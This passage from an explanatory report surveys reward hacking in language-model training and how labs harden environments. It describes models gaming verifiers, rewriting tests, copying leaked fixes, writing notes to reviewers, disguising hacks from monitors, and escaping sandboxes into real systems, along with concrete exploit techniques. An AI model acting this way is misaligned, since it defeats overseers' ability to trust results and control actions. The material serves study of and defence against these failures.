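Rajan makes no claim about the effect on training, but an early version of the paper proposed measuring it by training on broken and repaired tasks with the same amount of compute and comparing the results. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) ran such an experiment on MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises.

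Zhang trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 exercises, varying only the tests used for reward. One group of training runs had to pass the original tests, about three per exercise. The other had to pass a different set of about 105 generated tests per exercise. Both groups used the same random seeds. Before the runs, Zhang wrote down the main comparison and set a loss of less than 1.5 percentage points as acceptable. After 400 training steps, Zhang tested both groups on 292 new exercises, using the larger test sets for scoring. The group with the stricter reward scored 0.20 points higher, with an upper bound of 0.75.

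The weak tests rewarded bad code. They gave 8.37 points more reward during training than the strict tests did. Zhang examined all 2,821 attempts that passed the weak tests but failed the strict ones, and found that 47.6% were wrong. Many of the others were acceptable programs that the strict tests had rejected for poor reasons.

Zhang's explanation is that training rewarded mistakes the model was already making and taught it no new ones. The untrained model produced the same kinds of wrong answers, and their share of the rewarded attempts didn't grow. On the exercise where weak tests rewarded wrong code most persistently, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the model had not settled on a trick. A wrong program that passes also gets no advantage over a correct one in the same group, as with the two Django patches. Training favors wrong code mainly when a group has no correct attempt,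 which happened in about 12% of the groups where anything passed.

Zhang's evidence is careful but covers a small part of the problem. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, the exercises were short, and the longest runs, in a follow-up with two other models, lasted 800 steps. The models wrote a single answer to each exercise and had no workspace to search, and Zhang found no sign of deliberate exploits in the rewarded code. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when a capable agent finds a trick that works repeatedly. Zhang also didn't test whether the model became more likely to cheat elsewhere.

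Training can go much worse when the verifier has a flaw that the model can learn to exploit. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add decimal numbers and planted errors in the verifier. Flipping rewards at random only slowed learning. Then they made the verifier accept any answer containing a certain word. With "Certainly", the models learned to begin their answers that way and stopped improving too early. With "python", they learned to write imitation computer code followed by an arbitrary number, and their accuracy fell to nearly zero. The two verifiers had the same kind of flaw, but only with "python" did the models learn a way of answering that ruined their arithmetic. Planted errors like these are far easier to exploit than the gaps in a normal test suite, so the experiment shows that such a collapse is possible, not that it is typical.

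The evidence closest to real coding agents also suggests that weak tests do some harm. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 17,861 tasks from three public training sets. An auditing model wrote plausible but wrong patches and ran them through the scorer used in training. On 5,351 tasks (30%), such a patch earned full reward. The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter agent on different versions of the data, changing nothing else. Stronger tests lowered the agent's apparent success on the training tasks but improved its performance on new ones. This result should probably count for more than Zhang's for coding agents, even though Zhang's design was stricter, because it comes from long repository tasks of the kind companies train on.

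Zhang's experiment also produced a way to find the tasks that need attention, which takes little compute and uses the untrained model as the attacker. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 answers per exercise and calculated what share of those passing the original tests failed the stricter ones. Exercises with a higher share tended to produce more wrong rewards during training (a rank correlation of 0.80), and 18 of the 250 exercises accounted for about half of the wrong rewards. But the method can find only mistakes that the model already makes. Egashira and colleagues saw training collapse completely even when the verifier had wrongly accepted very few answers at the start, so a sample taken then would have given little warning.

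## What do AI companies do to harden their training environments?

An audit examines a fixed set of tasks, but a company training a model keeps adding tasks, and the policy attempts them in huge numbers. Training may therefore reinforce an exploit before anyone notices it. Anthropic and Xiaomi have described in some detail how they deal with this risk, and OpenAI has described part of its practice.

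### Buying and checking tasks

Companies build some environments themselves and buy others from startups and data vendors. Barber and Denain, who questioned 18 people, heard that a task usually costs $200 to $2,000. The startup Mechanize estimates that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task. A flawed task can therefore waste more money in training than it cost to buy, which gives companies a financial reason to check tasks.

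The hard part is checking the environments and the work that goes into them. One founder said that testing a grader against reward hacking takes "many many iterations". Another said the main bottleneck is maintaining quality while scaling up, because experts are fairly easy to find but hard to manage and check. A researcher worried about contractors who let language models do the work. Many of these people sell environments, so they have an interest in stressing quality, but Anthropic has described much the same problems in its own operation.

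Buyers also want tasks of the right difficulty. Several interviewees asked for a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts, partly because a task that no attempt passes may be impossible. However, an exploit can pass even an impossible task, so a single success is reassuring only if it didn't rely on one. One founder therefore wanted a person to solve tasks this hard without seeing the answer, which is better evidence that they can be solved without an exploit.

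Vendors don't always know how their customers use the environments. A vendor who never sees the training logs can't check them for exploits the policy found, so the customer has to do much of the later hardening.

### Anthropic's rollback, freeze and pause

Anthropic noticed Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to reward hack only late in training, and has since been building tools to catch bad behaviour during reinforcement learning. It started with a few classifiers, models that label behaviour as acceptable or suspect. By 2026 it was automatically reviewing all environments before and during training runs.

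In February 2026, while training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in code comments and replies. Some environments mentioned a reviewer in their prompts, but the model also wrote these notes in tasks that didn't. It was also adding many disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a copy of the model saved before it had learned these habits, and changed the environments before continuing.

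Changing the environments alone would probably not have been enough. Fixing an environment stops further updates from rewarding a habit, but the earlier updates remain in the weights. Restoring an earlier copy of the model removes those updates too, but also loses the other training done since. This works only if somebody notices the habit in time, which was easier here because the model wrote its appeals in plain text.

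Anthropic checked its environments before training for reward hacks and for prompts that didn't match what the environment rewarded, according to its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 7, 2026). The checks uncovered numerous problems, but Anthropic had not measured how many they missed and knew that it had trained on some flawed environments.

During training, a second set of monitors read the model's attempts. Anthropic tested these monitors on a varied set of realistic reward hacks. For about 90% of the hacks, the monitors caught the behavior often enough that Anthropic would have rated the problem as severe had it appeared in training. The monitors were unreliable when a model completed only the part of a task that would be graded, or stated a wrong answer so confidently that a grading model accepted it. These hacks leave less evidence because the model doesn't open forbidden files or change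 tests.

Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite records of successful hacks to make them harder to detect. After a single rewrite, the monitors still caught every hack often enough to rate it as severe. When the model could make up to 50 edits over ten rounds and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, it got about 40% of the hacks below that threshold. Anthropic considers this second test unrealistically hard because the monitors' verdicts aren't used as a reward, so a model in training gets no direct feedback on what they catch. Staff do act on the verdicts, though, for example by patching an environment.

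By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. A person had to decide on every flagged environment, and flaws were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them. The company had also discovered that in about 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes, a technical error gave the reward code access to the model's written reasoning. If that reasoning affects the reward, the model may learn to hide its thinking, which would make monitoring less useful.

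In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the underlying software so that every reward and environment had to follow an agreed specification, and asked the people responsible for each environment to test and repair it. It also rebuilt the review process, and each repaired environment had to pass a new certification before it could enter another training run.

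During the freeze, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix and reinstated them only once they were fixed. This figure combines exploits with broken tasks and configuration errors, and Anthropic gives no breakdown, so it isn't comparable to the hackability rates in the public audits. The flagged environments were already in use, so most of the flaws had presumably passed the earlier review.

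Better detection helps only if people act on the warnings. Anthropic's human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training longer than necessary. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. Rajan's audit had the opposite problem. A model approved faulty repairs, and running the code exposed the errors. Running the code could also settle some of Anthropic's disputed warnings, because an exploit that still earns full reward when someone runs it shows that the warning was correct.

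On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported another from its own testing. Although these incidents happened in evaluations, Anthropic also paused its unreleased models' higher-risk training environments for several weeks. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, the company wanted time to install real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes. By August 31, most training had resumed, but some environments still needed a manual review or an updated monitor.

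Anthropic's new monitor for evaluations blocks an attempt to break out of the sandbox, ends the task and alerts a person. Using the same monitor in training could encourage evasion. If the policy loses its reward when the monitor ends a task, training favours attempts that the monitor doesn't detect, including better-disguised ones. Anthropic says it modified the training version to avoid rewarding evasion, but doesn't say how.

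Anthropic suspects that its investment in environment quality prevented worse incidents, and that the remaining flaws contributed to the ones that occurred. It supports this with an experiment in which it deliberately trained a model on 80 hackable environments. The experiment is useful evidence of what bad environments can do, but it doesn't show how much the April repairs changed the models Anthropic released.

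### Xiaomi's repeated attacks before training

Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, develops a family of language models called MiMo. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes the training of two of them. Reinforcement learning cost $2.6 million for one and $0.9 million for the other. Each training step used 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts per task, or about 25,000 attempts.

MiMo tended to look up published fixes. On one Django task, it read the change history of the original ticket. On another, it installed a newer version of PyTest and searched its source code for the repair it was supposed to write.

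MiMo's developers began by trying to correct the model's habits in mid-training, a stage between general pre-training and reinforcement learning. They turned cases from early experiments into training examples in which MiMo reflects on its faulty reasoning, revises that step and continues with actions that fit the task. The original error stays recognisable, so the model sees both the tempting mistake and its correction. The developers report that this improved the model's alignment, but give no figure. If this made MiMo less inclined to cheat at the start of reinforcement learning, it would have had fewer chances to discover an exploit that earned reward.

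Builders may apply the reference solution while preparing a task, which can leave behind logs, compiled files and test results that reveal the fix. Xiaomi then removed these leftovers and blocked the familiar ways to find the fix through caches, later commits and the network. It also told the agent not to retrieve existing solutions.

The developers checked the tests separately. A coding agent attempted each task four times, and an auditing agent worked out what a correct solution required, judged the attempts, and compared its verdicts with the test results. The tests might be incomplete if they passed a solution the auditing agent judged wrong, or too strict if they failed one it judged correct. For tasks with a reference solution, the developers also ran the tests eight times to find any that gave inconsistent results.

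Xiaomi uses a different verifier for cybersecurity tasks, in which the agent has to construct an input that triggers a particular bug in a program. The verifier compares the type and location of the crash with those in the original bug report. The task description specifies both, so the agent is told exactly what will count. Checking only for a crash could reward triggering the wrong bug, because a complex program may have dozens of ways to crash. Another common check is whether the input crashes the old version but not the repaired one, but this can reject a correct answer if the official repair was incomplete.

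After the cleanup, the developers used a dedicated "hack agent" to attack the environments. They gave it examples of known exploits and let it search for others. The agent found many exploits that the developers had not seen during training and that the cleanup had missed. The developers fixed these and ran the agent again, which exposed more weaknesses. They repeated the cycle until the agent could no longer find a successful exploit in any environment.

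This procedure is more demanding than fixing a list of known leaks, and the repeated discoveries show that one pass would not have been enough. But the result still depends on the attacker, and Rajan's repeated runs showed that the same attacker can miss exploits in one run that it finds in another. Xiaomi's developers also expected the policy to find shortcuts that their hack agent had missed, so they kept auditing the policy's attempts throughout training and used the findings to make further repairs.

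### A grader inside the training run

Xiaomi also used a language model to correct rewards during training. On most coding tasks, the model examined all the attempts in a group together, with access to the code and the test results. When it confirmed that an attempt depended on an external or leaked answer, it set that attempt's reward to zero before the system calculated the group average.

This affects the update just as a failed test would. The copied fix scores below the group average, so the model becomes less likely to copy.

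With this correction in place, the share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout the training of both models. That share excludes exploits that Xiaomi's own grader missed or couldn't prove, and Xiaomi doesn't estimate how many the grader missed. If the share covers all 25,000 attempts in a training step, 2% would be about 500.

The low share could also have more than one cause. Cleaner environments may have left little to exploit, and the zero rewards may have taught the policy not to cheat. But because the grader's verdict affects the reward, training also favours exploits that the grader misses. Anthropic avoids this pressure by keeping its monitors out of the reward, though an exploit they catch can then keep earning reward until somebody intervenes. Telling these explanations apart in Xiaomi's case would require checking a sample of the attempts that the grader passed as honest.

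The same grader judged the quality of passing solutions. It compared how suitable, precise and limited in scope they were, whether they had unwanted side effects, and how well they fitted the project's conventions. Better solutions then received a larger part of the group's positive advantage, which is how far a passing attempt stands above the average. Suppose two passing attempts each have an advantage of 0.75, and the grader gives one full weight and the other half. Xiaomi's formula changes their advantages to 1.0 and 0.5, so the total remains 1.5. (In practice, it also limits how far this step can raise an advantage.)

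If the second solution were the Django patch that returns a fixed string, this adjustment would still leave it above the average. The rule for confirmed hacks wouldn't remove it either, because the patch doesn't depend on an external or leaked answer. The grader could give the patch a very low weight, but only a better test would make it fail.

The quality judgements nevertheless seem to have helped. Xiaomi trained the smaller model on coding tasks with and without the online grader. Without it, attempts quickly grew longer, more of them hit the length limit, and the pass rate became hard to improve. With it, the pass rate kept rising through step 52, and the number of turns stayed roughly stable.

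Separate audits of the policies' code found that, without online grading, policies under pressure to pass more tests increasingly used poor workarounds. They added code for compatibility problems that might not exist, loosened input checks, caught errors and ignored them, and changed settings specifically for the evaluation. Such changes can help a solution pass while hiding failures and making the program harder to maintain. Policies trained with the grader tended to write smaller patches that stayed within the request.

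Xiaomi doesn't report how common the workarounds were. The comparison also can't separate the effects of ranking solutions and cancelling confirmed hacks, since the grader did both. Still, most of these workarounds involve no leaked answer and no tampering, so better isolation would not have stopped them. They involve goals that tests capture badly, which Xiaomi used a model to judge. This judging used 12.7% of the compute for the larger model's reinforcement learning, and the model being trained may learn to fool the judge, as the agent in *Gaia2* did.

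### OpenAI's pause and monitoring

OpenAI has said more about how it monitors training runs than about how it vets individual environments. In July 2026, its models escaped their sandboxes during internal cybersecurity evaluations and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes this behavior partly to reward hacking in training.

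During a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code, inspected system settings and tested the limits of their tools. Training then reinforced this behaviour. In another case that OpenAI found, an agent that had to recreate a software package exploited an unknown flaw in the testing interface, copied the original package into its submission and received a high reward.

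OpenAI announced on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to harden its research environments, attack them, and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on August 26, while staff used smaller runs to test the safeguards.

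OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a small unit of text). They pass suspicious cases to more expensive automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. For the most serious alerts, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it watches. When OpenAI published *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) in late October, the system had four automated layers, with people responding to what they found.

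Monitoring can show staff that a verifier needs repair, usually after the policy has started probing it, but it doesn't fix the verifier. Its value for hardening therefore depends on how quickly staff stop the rewards and whether they also undo what the model has already learned, as Anthropic did in February.

OpenAI is also changing what its graders reward. On ExploitGym, the cybersecurity benchmark involved in the July incident, OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised during the break-in. An ordinary verifier gives the same zero to an agent that admits it can't solve a task as to one that fails, so an agent loses no reward by trying to cheat.

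OpenAI is expanding the use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This gives the model an honest way to earn reward when no solution exists. But the grader has to distinguish broken tasks from difficult ones, or the model could learn to give up on difficult tasks and call them impossible.

### What outsiders can check

Most of these accounts come from the companies themselves. They include embarrassing details, such as the warnings Anthropic wrongly dismissed, which makes them more believable than a list of successes would be. But outsiders can't recalculate Anthropic's 10% or 90% figures without the environments and test cases. Anthropic also removed parts of its April update, including some material on environment checks, which it cut mainly to protect intellectual property. It promised the full text to some external reviewers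 and made it available to its technical employees.

Xiaomi's work is easier to examine because the developers released training software, a record of the training run and a curated set of environments with their verifiers. Other researchers can attack those environments with newer models to see whether the hack agent missed anything. Checking the 2% figure would be harder because it would require the attempts from the original run and an independent judgement of each one.

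OpenAI gave two outside researchers much deeper access for a three-week test, described in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026). The researchers could read the company's code and monitor settings and interview about a dozen of its staff, and they found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement-learning runs when the test began on July 21, although OpenAI says it had been monitoring many of its frontier runs before the July incident. The two statements may refer to different systems. The test did not cover changes then in progress. The full 61-page report went to OpenAI's staff and is not public.

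Companies still decide whether to grant this kind of access. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who welcomed the pauses but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Verifying the environments themselves wouldn't necessarily require publishing them. Outside testers could plant known exploits in a company's training mix and count how many the company's review catches, much as Anthropic did when it tested its own monitors.

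## Can today's models harden environments against stronger ones?

Xiaomi's developers repaired their environments until their own hack agent could no longer break them. But a company may want its environments to hold up when it trains its next model, which will probably be better at finding exploits than any attacker it has now. Zhong and colleagues tested whether a weaker model can do the hardening if it gets more information and enough attempts, and an overlapping team, Zeng and colleagues, tested the same question four months later.

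### The hacker-fixer loop

The method assigns three roles to language models. A hacker tries to pass the verifier without doing the task, a fixer patches the verifier, and a solver does the task honestly to check that this still works. In the June version, the loop for one task runs as follows:

1. The solver attempts the original task up to four times. If it never passes, the researchers exclude the task.
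2. The hacker gets up to three attempts to earn full reward by cheating. After each failure, the next attempt starts with a summary of what went wrong. If all three fail, the task counts as robust and the loop ends.
3. The fixer reads the record of the successful attack and edits a copy of the verifier to block it. If the fixer thinks the attack was really an honest solution, it can mark it as such and change nothing.
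4. The solver attempts the task with the patched verifier. If it passes, the patch stays. Otherwise the patch is dropped, and the fixer tries again with the record of the failure.
5. The process returns to step 2, for up to ten rounds of attack.

Repetition matters because many tasks have several weaknesses, like the display task, which had three separate exploits. The solver is important because models often write tests that reject correct solutions, as Rajan found.

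A policy in training normally doesn't see the verifier's source code, but Zhong and colleagues let their hacker read it to compensate for the hacker's weakness. A stronger model might guess where a verifier is vulnerable, and a weaker one can find the same flaw by reading the code. Once the fixer has removed the flaw, it shouldn't matter how the hacker found it. For example, in 49 attempts on the KernelBench task without the source, no attacker used the trick of slowing down the reference program, while hackers who could read the source used it twice. The prompt also told the hacker to ignore exploits it would have almost no chance of finding without the code, such as overwriting an internal variable by name.

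Fixers working on different tasks also share patches through a common git repository. A fixer adds a patch only if it would help with other tasks, for example by protecting the timer. When new patches appear, the loops for the other tasks skip an attack round to merge them. A loop can't skip two rounds in a row, so it keeps searching for weaknesses in its own task.

On KernelBench, either addition alone provided most of the benefit. With neither, the loop ended after two rounds because the hacker found no new exploits, and the task counted as robust. Claude Opus 4.7 then attacked the patched verifier and succeeded 61% of the time, the same rate as before the patches.

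### One shared verifier or many separate ones

In the June study, Gemini 3 Flash served as both hacker and fixer. The researchers then tested the repairs with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, which couldn't see the verifier. In some attacks it received a description of an exploit others had published, and in others it had to find its own.

On KernelBench, 62% of attacks based on 15 known exploits succeeded before hardening, and none did afterwards. When the attacking models weren't given known exploits as hints, the success rate fell from 76% to 0% for Gemini and from 61% to 0% for Claude Opus 4.7. On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, the success rate of attacks based on eight known exploits fell only from 50% to 39%. The rate for attacks without hints fell more, from 39% to 17%.

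KernelBench was easier to harden because all its tasks use the same verifier, so a patch for one task works for the others. By the end, fixers working on 45 tasks had contributed 171 changes to a shared pool. The researchers measured their results on the first task, matrix multiplication. The final verifier for that task contained defences developed on 13 other tasks and none developed on matrix multiplication itself.

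Terminal-Bench tasks share some code for starting the tests, but each has its own checks, so improving the test for a virtual display doesn't help harden a task about repairing a statistics program. Bercovich and colleagues say that the exploits in their terminal dataset are harder to patch because they depend on the individual task and not on the common grading software.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the eight known exploits targeted the parts that Terminal-Bench tasks do share. Most replaced a program that the verifier needs, such as the shell, Python or the package installer. One left a background process that waited for the test script to appear and then overwrote it. This attack still worked 73% of the time after hardening, down from 87%. The tests ran in the container where the agent had been working, so even a well-written check could run on a shell the agent had replaced.

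In one comparison, hardening seems to have made the environments easier to exploit. When the hacker couldn't see the verifier, the success rate of known exploits on Terminal-Bench rose from 43% to 51%, counting only passes that a judge model confirmed as cheating. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the fixer didn't defend against these kinds of attacks because the hacker never tried them, and that the fixer's other patches added shell code that attackers could hijack.

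Some tasks can't be fixed by changing the verifier. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent has to destroy a file by overwriting it several times. Inside the container, the result looks the same as if the agent had just deleted the file.

### Patches that block honest work

To save money on KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues checked each patch by running the reference solution instead of using a model as the solver. One patch disabled a Python module to stop attackers from inspecting the verifier while it ran. The patch also broke `load_inline`, which relies on the same kind of inspection. `load_inline` is a standard function in the machine-learning library PyTorch for compiling custom GPU code, and the task instructions use it in their example. The reference solution never calls it and so still passed, leaving the fixer with no sign that anything was wrong.

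The final verifier blocked every attack, but it also rejected every honest solution that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote. In the eleventh round, one fixer happened to test a program that used `load_inline`, saw it fail and narrowed the patch. Two rounds later, the loop copied the stricter version back from the pool and undid the correction, so a shared pool can evidently spread mistakes as well as defences.

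The researchers then showed the fixer an honest solution that failed and asked for the smallest change that would let it pass. The fixer relaxed two defences. Honest pass rates returned to 98% for Gemini and 92% for Opus, and all the test attacks still failed. The reported drop from 62% to 0% refers to this corrected verifier.

The same correction had a different effect on the fifth-round verifier. Before the correction, none of Gemini's unhinted attacks succeeded, but no honest solutions passed either. Afterwards, 98% of honest solutions passed, and so did 61% of the attacks. Much of the verifier's apparent protection before the correction came from rejecting nearly everything.

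On Terminal-Bench, honest success fell from 76.1% to 65.2% even though a model acted as the solver. One task required the agent to debug a logistic regression, a common statistical model. The fixer added tests that compared the program's gradients with a reference's, which stopped attackers from merely reporting that the calculation had converged. But the tests also rejected solutions that used regularisation, a legitimate technique that changes the gradients.

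### Separating the grader first

Zeng and colleagues moved the verifier into its own sandbox before starting the loop. Their software runs the reference solution in a temporary container, records which files it changes, and uses this record to list the files the verifier should receive from the agent. The first list is broad and usually includes the agent's whole working folder, so the fixer can later shorten the list as well as patch the tests.

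They also made it harder for a bad patch to pass. A model reviews each patch for weakened tests, a set of earlier honest solutions has to pass again, and a solver has to complete the task from scratch without seeing the reference or the verifier. On an image classification task, all 11 earlier solutions passed after one patch, but a new solution failed because it needed a file that was no longer on the list. The fixer restored the file and kept the new defences.

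GPT-5.6 Luna hardened the environments in up to 15 rounds. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. Each figure is the share of individual attempts that succeeded, with three attempts per task. An attack counted as successful only if a judge model also confirmed that it was a hack.

| Claude Opus 5 | Original | After separation | After the loop |
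|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attacks | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attacks with descriptions of known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attacks with sight of the verifier | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest solving | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

Separation alone stopped most attacks based on the known exploits, the same eight that had resisted hardening in June. This supports the view that those exploits had survived because the agent and the tests shared a container. But separation hardly affected attackers that could read the verifier, since they can look for a wrong answer that the tests will accept. The loop helped more against these attacks, although most still succeeded.

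GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the same pattern, and after hardening, about 8% of their ordinary attacks succeeded. The results were weaker on 155 tasks from SETA, a collection of automatically generated terminal tasks that is probably closer to training data. The success rate of Opus's ordinary attacks fell from 90.1% to 35.1%, and its honest success rate fell from 95.3% to 90.3%.

The hardening cost an estimated $1.45 per Terminal-Bench task, excluding some of the judging and reviewing. Companies usually pay many times that for a training task, so they could afford far more rounds than Zeng and colleagues ran.

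### One repair or many

Zeng and colleagues also tried an alternative that takes less compute. They collected up to 15 successful attacks per task, then asked the fixer to repair the verifier once. They used the same tasks, after separating the grader, and also ran both methods without the checks that protect honest solutions. The figures are again for Opus 5.

| Method | Ordinary attacks | Attacks with sight of the verifier | Honest solving |
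|---|---|---|---|
| Separation only | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| One repair, with checks | 24.5% | 83.3% | 93.8% |
| One repair, no checks | 18.6% | 72.5% | 83.0% |
| Repeated repair, with checks | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |
| Repeated repair, no checks | 7.5% | 57.5% | 71.2% |

Repeated repair blocked more attacks than a single repair, whether or not the researchers used the checks. Without the checks, both methods looked more secure but rejected many more legitimate solutions.

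Repetition helps because a repair can create a new weakness that the hacker can find only afterwards, as a task about the astronomy library Astropy illustrates. The single repair added tests that relied on a comparison function from the numerical library NumPy, and the submitted code could alter that function. In the loop, the hacker replaced the function with one that did nothing. The fixer then wrote its own comparison function, the hacker overwrote that too, and the fixer finally put the comparisons directly into the tests. Opus 5, which could see the verifier, beat the single repair in all three attempts and the loop's version in none.

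Compute may explain part of the difference, since the single repair cost only $0.24 per task. Most of the gain against ordinary attacks came early. Their success rate was 18.3% after two rounds, 13.1% after five and 12.1% after 15. When attackers could see the verifier, their success rate kept falling, from 76.8% after two rounds to 63.1% by the end.

Wang and colleagues, a separate team, also found that one round of patching is rarely enough. Their patches stopped nearly all the original exploits on ten benchmarks, but when they reran their attacking system, the share of hackable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four. Those four had better isolation or more reliable scoring from the start. After three rounds, fewer than 10% of the tasks in those four benchmarks were hackable, and two of the four had no hackable tasks. However, the team measured this progress with the same attacker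 whose exploits had guided the patches, so the result is weak evidence of how well the patches would stop other attackers.

Software security has the same problem. In *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026), one agent patched known vulnerabilities in ordinary programs while another attacked each patch. In 41% of runs, the attacker found another way to exploit the vulnerability after the patch had blocked the first. On attacks that neither agent had seen, patches from repeated rounds of attack and repair blocked 84.7% of those that the official fix stops, compared with 78.1% for a single repair. They also blocked 62.5% of those that get past the official fix, compared with 42.1% for a single repair.

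Human programmers also make incomplete repairs. In 2016, the maintainers of a Java library tried to stop archives from writing files outside a chosen folder. Their check compared only the beginning of the path, so it treated a folder called `target_EVIL` as part of `target`. They fixed this more than nine years later.

### How far the protection carries over

The first of the three tests for a repair is whether it holds against a stronger optimiser than the one that exposed the flaw. On this evidence, repairs guided by Luna partly pass. They cut the ordinary attacks of three stronger models on Terminal-Bench by roughly two thirds or more, which they would not have done if they had blocked only the exploits Luna usually uses.

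But the rate per attempt understates how many exploits a policy might find. Given three ordinary attempts at each task, Opus 5 broke 17.6% of the hardened Terminal-Bench tasks and half of the hardened SETA tasks at least once. A policy in training may attempt each task far more than three times.

Much of the protection also depends on keeping the verifier hidden. Opus 5 broke 71.6% of the hardened Terminal-Bench tasks when it could read the verifier's code. On KernelBench, none of its ordinary attacks worked after the October hardening, but 81.1% of its attempts succeeded when it could see the verifier. A policy in training is probably somewhere between these two conditions, because its rewards carry some information about the hidden tests, whereas the attackers in the June study never learned whether their submissions had passed. Relying on a hidden verifier also means making a large assumption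 about what an adversary knows, and Hendrycks wanted defences that make as few assumptions as possible.

Whether a task counts as robust also depends on the hacker. One KernelBench task is to find a faster way to average numbers on a graphics processor. After several repairs, the hacker returned correct results when the verifier checked them and zeros when it timed the code. The fixer made the verifier check the timed results too. The hacker then computed the right answer once and reused it, so the fixer supplied new inputs for every run. The next three attacks failed, and the task counted as robust. Opus 5 later moved the calculation to the computer's main processor, where the graphics processor's timer didn't count it.

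The defenders and attackers in these studies are all existing models, and Luna and Sol even belong to the same GPT-5.6 series. Rajan's audit showed that newer attackers can break many more tasks, so a future model could well undo more of the protection than Opus 5 did. The June results on Terminal-Bench also suggest this, since the repairs worked much better against exploits that Gemini invented than against those that human researchers had published. Zhong and colleagues reply that the attacks models invent are closer to what happens in training. That is probably true today, but a stronger model may invent the kind of exploit that only people find now.

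The choice of tasks also limits the result. Zeng and colleagues picked their 102 tasks from those that Luna could both solve and hack. The loop needs a solver to confirm that an honest solution still passes, so it can't accept a patch on a task that the solver never completes. A weaker solver would probably fail most of the difficult tasks that companies want for training. Companies would then have to check patches with the reference solution, the same check that missed the broken `load_inline`.

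## What happens when a model finds new exploits during training?

The hacker-fixer loops tested environments against attackers that stayed the same. A policy in training changes with every update, so it may learn to use an exploit that neither it nor any attacker managed at the start. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, Xiaomi's developers therefore kept auditing attempts even after their hack agent could find no more exploits.

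### Why checks before training miss exploits

A model may try an exploit early in training and fail, then succeed with it later. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models on programming problems and let them rewrite the test function, without suggesting that they do so. In about the first ten steps, many attempts rewrote the tests, but most of these earned little reward because the new tests still checked the answer and the model's program got it wrong. The models then wrote honest solutions for about 15 steps. Around step 25, they began rewriting the tests again, this time with tests that any program would pass, and hacking soon dominated training.

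An audit of the starting models would have found clumsy hacking attempts that rarely worked, and one at step 20 would have found mostly honest work. Hacking returned because reward from honest solutions was scarce. Wu and Tang limited how many correct attempts could count in each update, and the lower the limit, the sooner the models went back to hacking. On easier problems, one of the two models never went back to hacking.

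How often the starting policy cheats doesn't reliably predict how soon hacking will become common. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) measured the first step at which at least half of all attempts were hacks, across 325 training runs. Some policies that cheated more at the start took longer to reach that point. The same starting policy also reached it at very different times when the researchers changed the order of the tasks, the number of attempts per task or the learning rate.

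Deng and colleagues fitted a simple simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict when reward hacking would begin in new training setups for a 4-billion-parameter model. Its estimate of the median onset was off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of the same setup. A company could use such a simulator to choose a safer order of training tasks. But the simulator is fitted to exploits that detectors recognised in earlier runs, so it can't predict new kinds of exploit.

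### One exploit among four attempts

Suppose a policy attempts the Django task four times. One attempt contains the honest fix, one returns the fixed string, and two fail. Before the repair, the average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1. After someone adds a test that the fixed string fails, the average drops to 0.25 and the standard deviation to about 0.433.

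| Attempt | Reward before | Advantage before | Reward after | Advantage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest fix | 1 | +1 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Fixed string | 1 | +1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Failure | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Failure | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |

The repair turns the exploit's advantage negative and gives the honest fix a stronger push than before. (Some training software uses a slightly different standard deviation, which gives +1.5 and −0.5 after the repair.)

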